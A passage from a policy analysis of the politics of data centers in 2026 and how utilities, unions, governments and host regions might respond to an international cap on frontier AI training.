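A mining company can put its machines in shipping containers and truck them to another site. AI data centers need elaborate cooling and fast connections, so George and colleagues expect them to be harder to move in the short term. But most of the money goes into equipment that fits on a truck. The computers at Hawesville, for example, will cost more than twice as much as the buildings. If one country banned frontier training, a developer could ship its chips abroad, provided its government allowed the export. It would also need a building in another country with enough power, and in 2026 the power would probably be harder to find than the building.

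Many developers could rent computers in another country and train there over the internet, without moving their old chips, which could serve users at home. Ethereum's miners put some of their graphics processors to other uses within days, and AI chips have many more uses. A ban in one country might therefore move the training it was meant to stop abroad and barely lower the country's electricity use. A government could reduce this shift by applying the ban to its companies' work abroad, but it could not bind foreign developers.

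Miners were also politically weak in a way that AI companies are not. When China shut down half the world's Bitcoin mining, people who owned Bitcoin could keep using it, because the software makes mining puzzles easier when miners leave. Few people outside the industry had a practical reason to object. Switching off AI data centers would interrupt services that businesses and households use every day, although a cap limited to training would not.

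AI companies are also much larger than cryptocurrency miners. Google's cloud division and a data center coalition are taking part alongside the miners in Québec's rate case, according to the regulator, Régie de l'énergie (2026). Governments also see AI as important to military and economic power, an argument that was never persuasive for Bitcoin mines. China lost little when its miners moved to Texas, but both China and the United States would regard the loss of their leading AI developers as a serious setback, so neither is likely to stop frontier training alone.

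An international cap would leave developers fewer places to go, but some might try to continue in secret, as miners did in China. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would cover clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, which draw about 18 kilowatts and would be easy to hide. A hidden miner with a few machines can still earn coins by joining a pool. But DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, so a hidden 16-chip cluster would need about 20 years to train a similar model. By 2026, V3 was well behind the best models. To compete with those, a developer would need thousands of chips working together, and a power company would notice a customer that large.

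## The pauses and votes of 2026 as a test of political strength

In 2026, data centers had the support of utilities, construction unions, most governors and the president, who were far better allies than Bitcoin miners ever had. They still lost nearly every local ballot measure that November, and two large states stopped approving some new projects, though neither state shut down a data center that was already running.

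### New York's pause on permits

New York's legislature acted first, passing the Responsible Data Center Development Act on June 4, 2026, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill would impose a one-year pause on state permits for new data centers of 20 megawatts or more. It would also require large data centers to buy at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources by 2030. Burns (2026) points out in *Behind the New York data center pause is legislation* that this requirement could apply to existing sites.

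On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower executive order instead of signing the bill. The law firm Davis Polk summarized the order's terms in a note to clients, *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). The state's environmental department must put on hold any application to build or expand a data center that can use 50 megawatts or more, unless it had already declared the application complete. The order does not cover local permits or routine state approvals granted to anyone who meets the requirements. It also exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. Davis Polk suggested that developers consider redesigning projects to stay below 50 megawatts.

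Hochul promised a pause of "up to one year" in a press release reposted as WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, but the order lasts until the state finishes a general study of data centers' environmental effects, however long that takes. The order also blocks environmental reviews of individual data centers during the study, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*, so a new project may have to start its own review afterward and lose more time than the pause itself.

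Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to New York's grid. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the development stopped by the moratorium at $10 billion, much less than that queue would suggest. At Hawesville, TeraWulf is spending $3.5 billion to $4 billion on buildings for 482 megawatts. At that price, $10 billion would pay for about 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of the queue.

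Business groups warned that the pause could hurt New York, Hughes and Chayes (2026) reported in *Business groups say Hochul's pause on data centers could hurt New York*. Lobbyists were more worried about other states. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the industry's real concern was "the precedent," according to Long and Webb (2026) in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*. But some of the industry's advisers were relieved. *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium*, a note by the law firm Cuddy & Feder, calls the order "a more sensible approach" than the legislature's bill, which the firm expected to discourage investment in every kind of digital infrastructure.

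The bill's supporters rallied on December 2, while it was still on its way to the governor, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

In 2022 Hochul took almost six months to sign a limited moratorium on cryptocurrency mining, waiting until she had won election. In 2026 she acted within six weeks of the legislature's vote, with another election ahead of her. Delay had apparently become politically riskier than action. New York is a weak test of utilities' strength, though, because most of its utilities own power lines but few power plants. They had much less to gain from new data centers than Entergy does in Louisiana.

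Long and Webb reported in July that lawmakers in 15 states had introduced bills in 2026 to pause data center construction, but only the legislatures of Maine and New York had passed one. Maine's legislature approved its bill in April, but the governor did not sign it. The bill had not taken effect by July, when New York's order became the first statewide pause.

### The Texas audit

Texas has the country's second-largest data center market and will probably overtake Virginia. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, called the state the "epicenter" of AI development in 2025. On August 3, 2026, he ordered the state's utility commission and ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, to audit the data centers waiting to connect. No project could move forward until the audit was complete, and any that failed would be denied a connection, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott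 Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

Governor Greg Abbott justified the state audit of Texas data center projects by pointing out that some data centers had ignored a state survey of their water and power use (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). Developers must disclose their tax breaks, owners, power and water use, and efforts to limit the effects on neighbors. More than 1,800 projects, most of them data centers, were waiting for 474 gigawatts of power.

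The audit was much smaller than the announcement implied. On August 14, officials told the utility commission that it would cover only the 250 to 300 projects in "Batch Zero," the first group that ERCOT is studying together instead of one at a time. Their power requests total about 200 gigawatts, more than twice the grid's record demand. ERCOT had already planned to check these projects, and it moved the checks to the front of the process and added a few requirements, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). It still expected to finish studying the batch by its original deadline of April 2027. The commission also let ERCOT keep processing large projects during the audit, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

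An early estimate of the damage therefore looks too high. Three days after the order, BloombergNEF warned that it could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). Even $15 billion would be only about $300 per kilowatt delayed, or 4 percent of what TeraWulf is spending per kilowatt on its buildings in Kentucky. If ERCOT meets its April deadline, most projects will lose little time.

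At least 43 companies that build data centers publicly endorsed Abbott's approach. Power companies endorsed ERCOT's plan to study projects in batches, according to Patel (2026), in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*. Both groups had good commercial reasons. The queue held so many doubtful projects that ERCOT could not issue a demand forecast, and a developer with land, money and a tenant gains if the audit removes rivals that have none. Officials thought 65 of the 200 gigawatts in Batch Zero were the most likely to be built by 2032, according to Webb (2026), in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*. The state could therefore reject about two thirds of the batch without stopping the projects most likely to be built.

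Abbott was also running for reelection. A Fox News poll in late July put him one percentage point ahead of his Democratic challenger, Gina Hinojosa, in a state that had not elected a Democratic governor in more than 35 years. Hinojosa wanted a moratorium until the legislature met again and accused Abbott of having "taken millions from data center CEOs." Adrian Shelley, the Texas director of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the audit "another Band-Aid."

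ERCOT did not expect the first projects to move forward until mid-December. Projects that don't respond to the audit or don't pass it will lose their place in the batch, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

| | New York's order | New York's bill | Texas's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size covered | 50 megawatts or more | 20 megawatts or more | Probably 75 megawatts or more |
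| What it stops | Incomplete applications for state environmental permits | State permits for new data centers | Grid connections for projects in the first batch |
| Duration | Until the state finishes its study, expected within a year | One year | Until the audit ends, expected in mid-December |
| Data centers already operating | Affected only if they expand | Possible new rules on power and water | Not affected |

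In *Texas imposes new audit requirement for data center projects*, Greenberg Traurig's lawyers infer the Texas threshold from the size of the projects that ERCOT reviews. Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* confirms that the order does not apply to operating data centers.

Texas utilities had more to fear from a dispute over power lines. Days before Abbott's order, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick and state senator Charles Schwertner, both Republicans, urged the utility commission to reject $33 billion of extra-high-voltage lines. On the same terms as the earlier $3 billion gas plant, the lines would earn shareholders about $1.65 billion in the first full year. Landowners along the routes complained that the approval process gave them too little time to take part. The lines would also serve oil and gas fields, so data centers were not their only justification.

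### What voters decided in November

Voters in ten states decided 41 local data center measures in the November 2026 elections and sided against the industry in 40 of them, according to *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino, 2026).

That result exaggerates how unpopular data centers are, because measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have organized or a project has already caused a dispute. A town that is content with its data center taxes has little reason to hold a vote. Polls are a better guide to general opinion, and they also show majority opposition. In a Gallup poll in March 2026, 71 percent of Americans opposed a data center in their area. About six in ten support limiting the number of new ones, including most Democrats and most Republicans, according to the Associated Press's *Data center bill falls short in Senate as lawmakers take final votes* (2026).

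Gallup found less opposition to a nearby nuclear plant, at 53 percent, than to a nearby data center. Jobs may be part of the reason, since a reactor employs far more permanent workers, but the poll cannot separate the effect of jobs from that of noise, water use or higher bills.

The ballot measures and the Gallup question did not measure what people think of AI. People who use chatbots every day can vote against a noisy data center in their neighborhood, while those who fear AI can vote for one because it will pay for a school. Some data centers also do little AI work. People can favor a technology without wanting it nearby. Other Gallup polls have found, for example, that most Americans favor nuclear power but more than half would oppose a plant in their area.

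Some politicians treated the elections as a verdict on AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wrote afterward that her party's first act should be "a pause on advanced AI development." Senator Bernie Sanders had earlier linked a pause on construction to AI's effects on privacy, children's mental health and human survival. Opponents of data centers include people with quite different aims. A cap on frontier training would address Ansari's concern, but it would do little for a family bothered by noise from cooling fans or a rising electricity bill, because most of the computers would keep running.

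### Candidates and utility commissioners

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and two of their new senators had campaigned against data centers. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown beat the Republican incumbent, Jon Husted, whom he called the "face of data centers." Husted had promoted the state to the industry as lieutenant governor, and the Senate Republicans' campaign committee warned in a memo that this could lose him the seat. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed, who said that "people really effing hate data centers," also won.

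It is hard to tell how many votes the issue changed, because Democrats did well across the country, Brown had already won three Senate elections in Ohio before losing one in 2024, and the Michigan seat was already Democratic. The candidates' conduct is better evidence of the issue's political strength. Husted spent the last weeks before the campaign break promoting a bill meant to make data centers pay for their power lines, rather than defending them as an asset he had helped bring to Ohio. Both governors who ordered pauses had previously welcomed AI investment, and both also faced voters that November.

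Electricity bills gave candidates an easy argument against data centers. Gioino cites a Bloomberg analysis that found wholesale electricity prices near some data centers had risen as much as 267 percent in five years. That is the extreme case, and wholesale power is only part of a household's bill, but few candidates would want to explain these caveats to voters during a campaign.

Elections for utility commissions could matter more to power companies than a Senate race, because commissioners approve plants and rates. Georgia shows that these elections can threaten a utility, but also that the threat has limits. In November 2025, after several years of rising bills, voters there replaced two Republican commissioners with Democrats. In December, before the new members took office, the commission unanimously approved about 10 gigawatts of new capacity for Georgia Power, mostly to serve data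 centers. The chief executive of Southern Company, which owns Georgia Power, was still confident about the company's plans after the 2026 elections.

Commissioners in Georgia serve staggered terms, so voters can replace only some of them at a time. A new majority can refuse the next plant or bargain harder over rates, but it would have much more trouble revoking a project's approval once the utility has spent money on it.

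### How the Ratepayer Protection Act failed

On September 16, 2026, before the elections, the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. The bill would require state utility commissions to consider rules that charge data centers and other very large customers for the grid upgrades they need. A commission would have to start within one year and finish within two, but it could decide to change nothing.

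The next day, Husted asked the Senate to pass the bill without a recorded vote, a request any senator can block. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, objected and offered a stricter bill that would require large customers to pay for the upgrades. Ohio's other Republican senator, Bernie Moreno, objected to that bill, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

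The House bill came up again on September 30 and failed 57 to 43, three votes short of the 60 it needed to advance. The four Democrats who supported it were Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless." The Republican leader, John Thune, accused Democrats of blocking it to deny Republicans a win in an election year. Both had a point, since the bill required very little and passing it would have helped Husted in a race that could decide control of the Senate.

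This bill would have written into law parts of a pledge that many technology companies and utilities had already signed, so they had little reason to fear it. The 417 votes in the House show that hardly anyone in Congress wanted to defend charging households for data centers' power lines. The vote was therefore not a victory for data centers over their critics, but the outcome still suited companies that dislike binding rules, because Congress adopted neither bill.

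Heinrich's bill would also divide the industry. If a hyperscaler pays for a new line upfront, the utility generally cannot add that money to its rate base, so its shareholders earn no return on it. A utility would rather build the line with its own capital and recover the cost from the data center over many years. Heinrich's approach would be safer for households, since they could not be left paying for the line if the data center closed.

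### Money, unions and the White House

President Trump supports data center construction and has offered data center owners a way to answer complaints about electricity bills. In March 2026, technology companies signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, promising to build, bring or buy the power their data centers need. By September, more than 300 utilities, cooperatives, hyperscalers and others had joined. The pledge is voluntary, so it gives households no right to lower bills. It may also reduce utilities' business by encouraging data centers to bring their own power plants.

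AI companies have plenty of money for elections, but they disagree about policy. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards. This money was mainly meant to influence rules for AI models, and it gave county residents no new reason to accept a substation.

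Utilities' political spending is older and more closely tied to the decisions that affect their profits. Dominion has long been one of the largest corporate donors to Virginia's legislators. In response to its influence, the advocacy group Clean Virginia gives money to candidates who refuse Dominion's. FirstEnergy lost its nuclear subsidy in Ohio after its bribes were exposed. Political money probably helps a utility most in legislative committees and rate cases, which few voters follow, and least in a local referendum on a project they can see.

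Construction unions can offer a large group of workers who want the projects, which the companies lack. Gioino reports that building-trades unions see data centers as a large source of jobs and oppose moratoriums. They could not prevent New York's pause, but they may gain from it. Hochul's order calls for a framework that gives unions a role in negotiations and favors project labor agreements, which set wages and conditions for a whole site before work begins. A union electrician who loses a year of data center work could get better terms on later jobs.

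Unions' interests also differ from those of the companies that own finished data centers. Electricians depend on new construction for work, so a halt to building threatens unions immediately, but a rule about which models run in an existing data center hardly affects them.

### Subsidies, new limits and existing sites

In 2026, the industry's political power declined most clearly in its ability to win subsidies. While other states were restricting their sales tax exemptions for data centers, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed repealing her state's exemption for the largest ones. Politicians can end a subsidy more easily than they can stop construction, because ending a subsidy raises money and lets the projects continue.

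The power of data center supporters to stop new limits depends on whether a state or a town decides. Communities had adopted more than 100 moratoriums by July, according to Linklaters' *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*. Only two of the 15 state legislatures with moratorium bills had passed one by then, and neither bill had become law. Many bills fail without lobbying, so this is only a rough measure of the industry's influence. But a governor or legislator has to weigh investment, union jobs and competition with other states, while a town can refuse a project and let another town take it.

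Opponents mostly asked for limits on new data centers, and no state seriously tested the industry's power to keep its existing ones, so their survival is weak evidence of political strength. Existing data centers are probably still in a strong position. They have permits, contracts and paying users, and local budgets already include their taxes. Their owners can also sue, a threat that made Loudoun's supervisors hesitate even over unfinished projects. The New York bill would come closest to a real test because it could make operating data centers change how they buy power or use water, though it would not close them.

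A project that loses a local vote can also move. This protects an AI company much better than it protects the places and companies that hoped to profit from the project. If a developer leaves New York for Pennsylvania, the New York county loses property tax and the local utility loses a customer, since neither can move with the project. An independent power producer with plants in PJM, the regional grid that includes Pennsylvania, gains. Pauses in a few states therefore shift gains from some of these interests to others more than they reduce the total. That would change if so many places refused data centers that developers had trouble finding sites with enough power.

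A national pause would prevent developers from moving projects elsewhere in the country. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to impose one in 2026, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, endorsed the idea. Most Democrats in Congress had not joined them by July. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who helps lead his party's House commission on AI, objected that a pause would "hand AI over to China." Husted argued similarly for the Ratepayer Protection Act, warning that China would gain ground if communities kept rejecting data centers. The argument about China is among the industry's most effective in Washington, but it depends on the United States stopping alone. It would lose most of its force against a limit that China had also accepted and that inspectors could verify.

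## How each group would respond to an international cap

Even if China joined the agreement, utilities, power producers and host regions would judge a cap by what they stood to lose from it. Most of their public statements are about construction bans, so their views on a training limit have to be inferred.

The table shows how each of the three cap designs would affect each group. The losses and payment terms follow from the contracts, tariffs and tax rules in the earlier cases. The responses, in italics, are predictions.

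| Group | Run-size limit | Research limit | Building halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated utility | Loses almost no sales. Customers owe their minimum bills. *Neutral* | Loses sales where one campus does mostly research. That customer owes its minimum bill. *Neutral, or seeks compensation* | Loses the profit on plants it has not built. Signed customers may owe construction costs or exit fees; others owe nothing. *Opposes* |
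| Independent power producer | Loses almost nothing. Buyers owe what their contracts require. *Neutral* | May get slightly lower market prices, which nobody makes up. Contract buyers still pay. *Neutral while power is scarce* | Loses high capacity prices and future contracts. Nobody makes up the difference. *Opposes* |
| Reactor developer | Loses almost nothing. Existing agreements stand. *Neutral* | May lose buyers who hold only options and owe nothing more. *Seeks compensation or other buyers* | May lose most of its customers, who give up only what they have already paid. *Opposes* |
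| State | Loses almost no revenue. Nobody owes it compensation. *Neutral* | Loses some income tax where researchers work. Nobody owes it compensation. *Neutral* | Loses construction jobs but also gives up less sales tax. Nobody owes it compensation. *Usually opposes, unless voters want a pause* |
| County | Loses almost nothing. Owners owe tax on their servers, busy or idle. *Neutral* | Loses revenue if owners buy fewer servers. They owe tax only on what they have. *Neutral, or seeks compensation if it hosts a research campus* | Loses growth in revenue. Existing data centers still owe tax. *Opposes if it needs the growth; otherwise neutral or supportive* |
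| Construction union | Loses almost no work. Nobody owes its members compensation. *Neutral* | Loses work if developers postpone campuses. Nobody pays for jobs that never start. *Neutral or mildly opposed* | Loses years of work, with no one bound to pay for it. *Opposes* |

A building halt is the most expensive design for every group. The limits aimed directly at training would cost them much less.

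The middle column assumes that chips taken off research are put to other uses. If owners instead had to switch off every chip that inspectors could not verify, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides, whole campuses could shut down for months. Utilities and counties would then have good reason to demand compensation even under a limit on training.

### Growth that exists only in forecasts

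The losses also depend on how far a project has got:

| Stage | Run-size or research limit | Building halt | Who has a claim to payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating site | Keeps running, with more inference | Keeps running | The utility or producer, under its tariff or contract |
| Contracted but unbuilt | May shrink or open late | Stops, unless the halt exempts it | The utility, for construction costs and exit fees; a reactor developer often has no claim |
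| Unsigned request | May never turn into a contract | Cannot go ahead | Nobody |

Governments could weaken opposition to a halt by exempting projects already under construction. According to *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026), data centers with 56.7 gigawatts of capacity were under construction in the United States in early November 2026. By comparison, all the country's data centers drew an average of about 22 gigawatts in 2024. This exemption would give electricians another year or more of work and utilities several years of growth, but it would make the halt much less effective.

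Most of the expected growth is at an earlier stage. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reported an estimate by Orennia, an energy analytics firm, that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk after the midterm elections, concentrated in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Thomas, who writes for the data company Cleanview, counted 158.6 gigawatts, or 41 percent of the national pipeline, in nine states whose governor or governor-elect had promised or imposed a pause. Texas, Ohio and Georgia accounted for 130.5 gigawatts of that total.

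These totals greatly overstate what power companies could lose in the next few years, because they include projects that may never open. Shortly before the vote, *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecast that US data centers would add 62.2 gigawatts in 2028, most of it not yet under construction. About 30 gigawatts of that was in states where at least one candidate for governor wanted a pause.

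A pause need not delay every project in a state. In September, Barkin and colleagues estimated that only 1.5 of roughly 20 gigawatts under local restrictions faced delay, because most projects already had legal protection or would not need the affected permit until the restriction ended. State restrictions reach further than local ones. Texas, for example, has also frozen environmental permits, including those for power plants at data centers. The pauses promised in 2026 therefore probably threaten between a few gigawatts and 30 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2028. An international halt that lasted for years would threaten nearly everything not yet under construction, because developers could not simply wait it out.

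If utilities built gas plants for 30 gigawatts of data centers at Entergy's original cost of about $1,400 per kilowatt, they would invest $42 billion. On the same terms as the earlier $3 billion example, shareholders would earn about $2.1 billion in the first full year. A one-year pause would postpone that profit, and a permanent halt would eliminate it. Customers who had not signed contracts would owe nothing.

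Power companies would have trouble proving how much of this growth they had lost to a cap. London Economics International (2025), a consulting firm, found that projections of US data center demand exceeded what the world's chip manufacturers could supply. Utilities in PJM have since lowered their forecasts. As a result, a planned purchase of backup supply for data centers could shrink from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630, according to Utility Dive's *How voters could shape electricity policy* (2026). Vistra's chief executive, James Burke, said that speculation had inflated connection queues across the country (Howland, 2026, *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*). Vistra earns most of its money from existing plants, so Burke could be more candid than a utility executive whose spending plan depends on the queue.

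### Whether customers would still have to pay

The table assumes that data center customers would honor their contracts, but their lawyers would look for a way to end or avoid them, probably starting with two common kinds of clause. A force majeure clause excuses a party when an event beyond its control prevents it from performing. A change-in-law clause settles who pays when a new law makes the contract illegal or more expensive to carry out.

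Force majeure would probably not help a power buyer much. The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association of investor-owned utilities, publishes a standard wholesale power contract that does not excuse a buyer who has lost its market or can no longer use or resell the power at a profit. If a treaty stopped a company's research, the company would still owe the seller under those terms, since it could use the electricity for inference or sell it to someone else.

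Utilities and producers often negotiate large data center contracts individually, so terms may differ, and the full texts are rarely public. AEP Ohio's published tariff leaves some room for dispute because it refers to a customer "choosing" to reduce its use.

If a contract has no clause covering the new law, a judge might ask whether that law has destroyed the contract's whole purpose. American courts faced this question when governments banned alcohol in the early twentieth century. They often released tenants whose leases allowed them to run only a saloon, but generally made tenants keep paying rent if they could use the building for something else. By analogy, a data center operator would have a weak case for release if the facility could still serve users, and a better one if it were under an order to switch off. No court has yet applied these rules to a limit on AI.

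Power companies would also have trouble getting the government to compensate them for lost sales. In 1918, the United States requisitioned a steel company's output for the war, and a customer, Omnia Commercial, lost a valuable contract to buy steel. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Supreme Court held that the government had not taken the contract and owed the customer nothing. A power producer whose customer bought less because of a treaty would probably lose for the same reason.

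Companies that wanted compensation would therefore have to get it from legislators or utility commissions. California set a precedent in 1996, when it opened its electricity market to competition and let utilities collect their stranded costs through a charge on customers' bills. The utilities supported that law. But it would be hard to ask voters who already blame data centers for their bills to accept a similar charge.

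Some utilities are moving the risk from ratepayers to shareholders. Latitude Media's *Can GenCos solve the data center power problem?* describes a structure called a "GenCo," in which a utility's affiliate owns the plants built for one customer so that ordinary ratepayers do not finance them. The utility's shareholders would have more to lose from a cap than Entergy's do, and so more reason to oppose one or to insist on a contract that makes the customer pay whatever happens.

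### Who has most reason to fight

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a few people with a lot at stake organize more easily than many people with a little at stake. Members of a large group benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they helped, so most do nothing. In upstate New York, for example, cryptocurrency mining cost the average household an estimated $88 a year, too little to justify hiring a lobbyist, while the few power producers that gained from mining each had far more at stake.

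Olson also explained that some large groups still organize because they offer members something people cannot get without joining. Construction unions find their members work, and once organized for that purpose, they can also lobby. Homeowners who benefit from Loudoun County's data center taxes have no comparable organization.

On this theory, a cap on frontier training would start at a disadvantage. Everyone would share the benefit of a lower risk from AI, while the costs would fall on developers, chipmakers and some of their suppliers. Clean air rules have the same pattern in a classification by the political scientist James Q. Wilson, which Colgan, Green and Hale use in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*. Such rules usually need an advocacy group or a politician to organize the many people who would benefit.

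Colgan and colleagues add that owners' behavior depends on what could happen to their property. They call politics "existential" when an owner could lose something centrally important altogether, whereas ordinary disputes are about how much each side gets. An owner who can sell an asset without a loss, or turn it to another use, has less reason to fight. A bank can sell its oil shares and buy others, but an oil company has few such options because its reserves, drilling equipment and refineries are useful only for fossil fuels.

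The theory predicts that AI developers would resist a cap most strongly, since their value depends on making better models. Among the groups in the table, a young reactor company with one design and a few technology companies as customers most resembles the oil company. A utility is much safer because its wires and plants can serve anyone. But an asset's flexibility also depends on its location, and ten gas plants in northeastern Louisiana would be hard to use fully without Meta.

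Colgan and colleagues point out that owners may also back a restriction that hurts their competitors more than themselves. A building halt would make existing data centers scarcer and probably more valuable, as long as demand for AI held up. Their owners might accept a halt quietly, and the assessed value of Loudoun's data centers could rise. Companies that had not yet built would object the most.

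Electric utilities have previously fought policies that threatened their assets. Jessica Green's *Existential Politics* counts them among the fossil fuel interests working to slow decarbonization, according to the University of Toronto. But climate policy can force a gas plant to close, while a limit on AI training would leave the plant open and affect only one use of its electricity.

### Whether the type of computing matters to a power plant

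Power plant owners earn the same from a kilowatt-hour used to train a model as from one used to answer a question (inference). This suggests they have almost no reason to resist a cap that does not limit inference.

The earlier cases mostly support this. Paying users would have quickly taken up the chips freed from research in 2026, and generators in China's Bitcoin-mining regions found other buyers for their power after the ban.

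The argument is weaker for the future, because people may use AI less if it stops improving. Investors already connect power producers' prospects with those of frontier developers. Dow Jones warned, in a report carried by Morningstar in November 2026, that a disappointing stock market debut for Anthropic could increase doubts about data center plans. A cap would probably cause a larger fall in share prices on the day governments announced it, before any data center used less electricity. That fall alone would give executives whose pay depends on the share price a reason to oppose the cap.

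AI companies could also ask their suppliers for help. A utility that hopes to sign a 5-gigawatt contract with Meta would hesitate to endorse a policy Meta opposed, even if the utility expected to sell just as much electricity under it. Power plant owners would probably do little on their own initiative to oppose a training limit, but they might sign a customer's letter to Congress against it.

### What unions and utilities say about a moratorium

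The nearest direct evidence comes from the federal moratorium bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced in 2026. It would ban building or expanding data centers until Congress passed a comprehensive law on AI's economic, environmental and safety effects (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

Construction unions quickly opposed a ban on data center construction. In May 2026, the electricians' union IBEW urged its roughly 900,000 members in a memo to lobby Congress against any such ban and for strong labor standards, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). The building trades' federation, North America's Building Trades Unions, had already endorsed a Senate bill that sets labor conditions for data centers (NABTU, 2026).

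Unions in Maine supported a bill to study possible restrictions on data centers, but withdrew their support when legislators added a temporary ban (Plautz, 2026, *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules*). The governor vetoed the bill. Jason Shedlock, who leads the state's building trades council, objected to legislators who dismissed data center work as temporary, saying that "the construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs."

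Unions sometimes oppose conditions on data center construction too. In Colorado, a Democratic senator tried to win unions over by adding tax breaks to a bill that set clean energy and other requirements. The unions still opposed it, arguing that it could send construction to Wyoming, and the sponsor withdrew it. An international halt would remove the fear of losing work to a neighboring state, but only because it would stop construction everywhere.

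A limit on training AI might divide unions less than a building halt does. National Nurses United and the American Association of University Professors have endorsed the federal moratorium, though the nurses object largely to how hospitals use AI. The American Federation of Teachers wants safeguards but not a moratorium. In June, the AFL-CIO, the federation most of these unions belong to, asked for union labor on data centers and rules on AI at work. A training cap could appeal to members who fear more capable AI while taking little work from electricians. But data center companies value the building trades' political support, and OpenAI and Microsoft have formed partnerships with the trades on worker training and labor standards. Developers could use those relationships to seek help against a cap even if it threatened few construction jobs.

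Utilities have been more cautious. Before the elections, Garrick Rochow, chief executive of Michigan's CMS Energy, blamed political "spin" for permitting setbacks (Martucci (2026), in *CMS Energy CEO predicts data center ‘progress’ after midterms*). Afterward, executives talked less about their data center pipelines and more about other sources of growth, affordable bills and good relations with incoming officials, according to Lutz (2026), in *2026 Q3 earnings roundup*. Duke Energy kept its $103 billion spending plan, much of it for gas plants (Penrod (2026), in *Duke Energy to stay course on data center-fueled growth plan*).

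A utility depends on state officials for nearly all its income, so it has good reason to avoid conflict with newly elected ones. It would be freer to oppose an international cap through its trade association in Washington, the Edison Electric Institute. The institute's chief executive, Drew Maloney, has said that connecting data centers responsibly "creates win-wins in our communities" (White House's *What They Are Saying* (2026)). His statement suggests that the institute would oppose a halt to data center construction, but it is weak evidence of how the institute would respond to a limit on AI training.

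State officials mostly bargain over the terms of construction. In May 2026, the governors of Pennsylvania and New Jersey proposed new data center standards that included protections for workers. Pennsylvania's would require at least 200 construction jobs per project. A national government that wanted to halt construction could also try to protect these workers' jobs, for instance by paying for transmission lines that data center electricians could build.

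### Host regions in China and Malaysia

An international cap would also need the cooperation of foreign regions that host data centers, some of which subsidize them to attract more. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the Chinese provinces of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese AI chips, which need more power than Nvidia's for the same work.

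Officials in these provinces, like those in Louisiana or Texas, want investment and a use for local power. But they have less ability to resist a national decision, as the quick provincial bans on Bitcoin mining in 2021 showed. A cap would also save the provinces some of what they spend on subsidies. Officials would probably comply in public if Beijing signed a treaty. The greater danger is that they would overlook a data center they had worked hard to attract, so inspectors could not rely on their reports.

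Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, has gained from restrictions elsewhere. Singapore largely stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022, and many developers built in Johor instead. Chinese companies have also trained models in Malaysia, where they could use Nvidia chips that American export rules kept out of China, as the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025.

If Malaysia stayed outside a cap, Johor could attract developers who wanted to keep training, and its landowners and power suppliers would gain business as each other country joined. American counties would have no such opportunity if the United States signed the treaty. Malaysia's dependence on imported chips could give it a reason to join anyway. If the United States and its partners sold AI chips only to countries in the agreement, Johor would earn more by hosting permitted inference as part of the agreement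 than by staying out with empty data centers.
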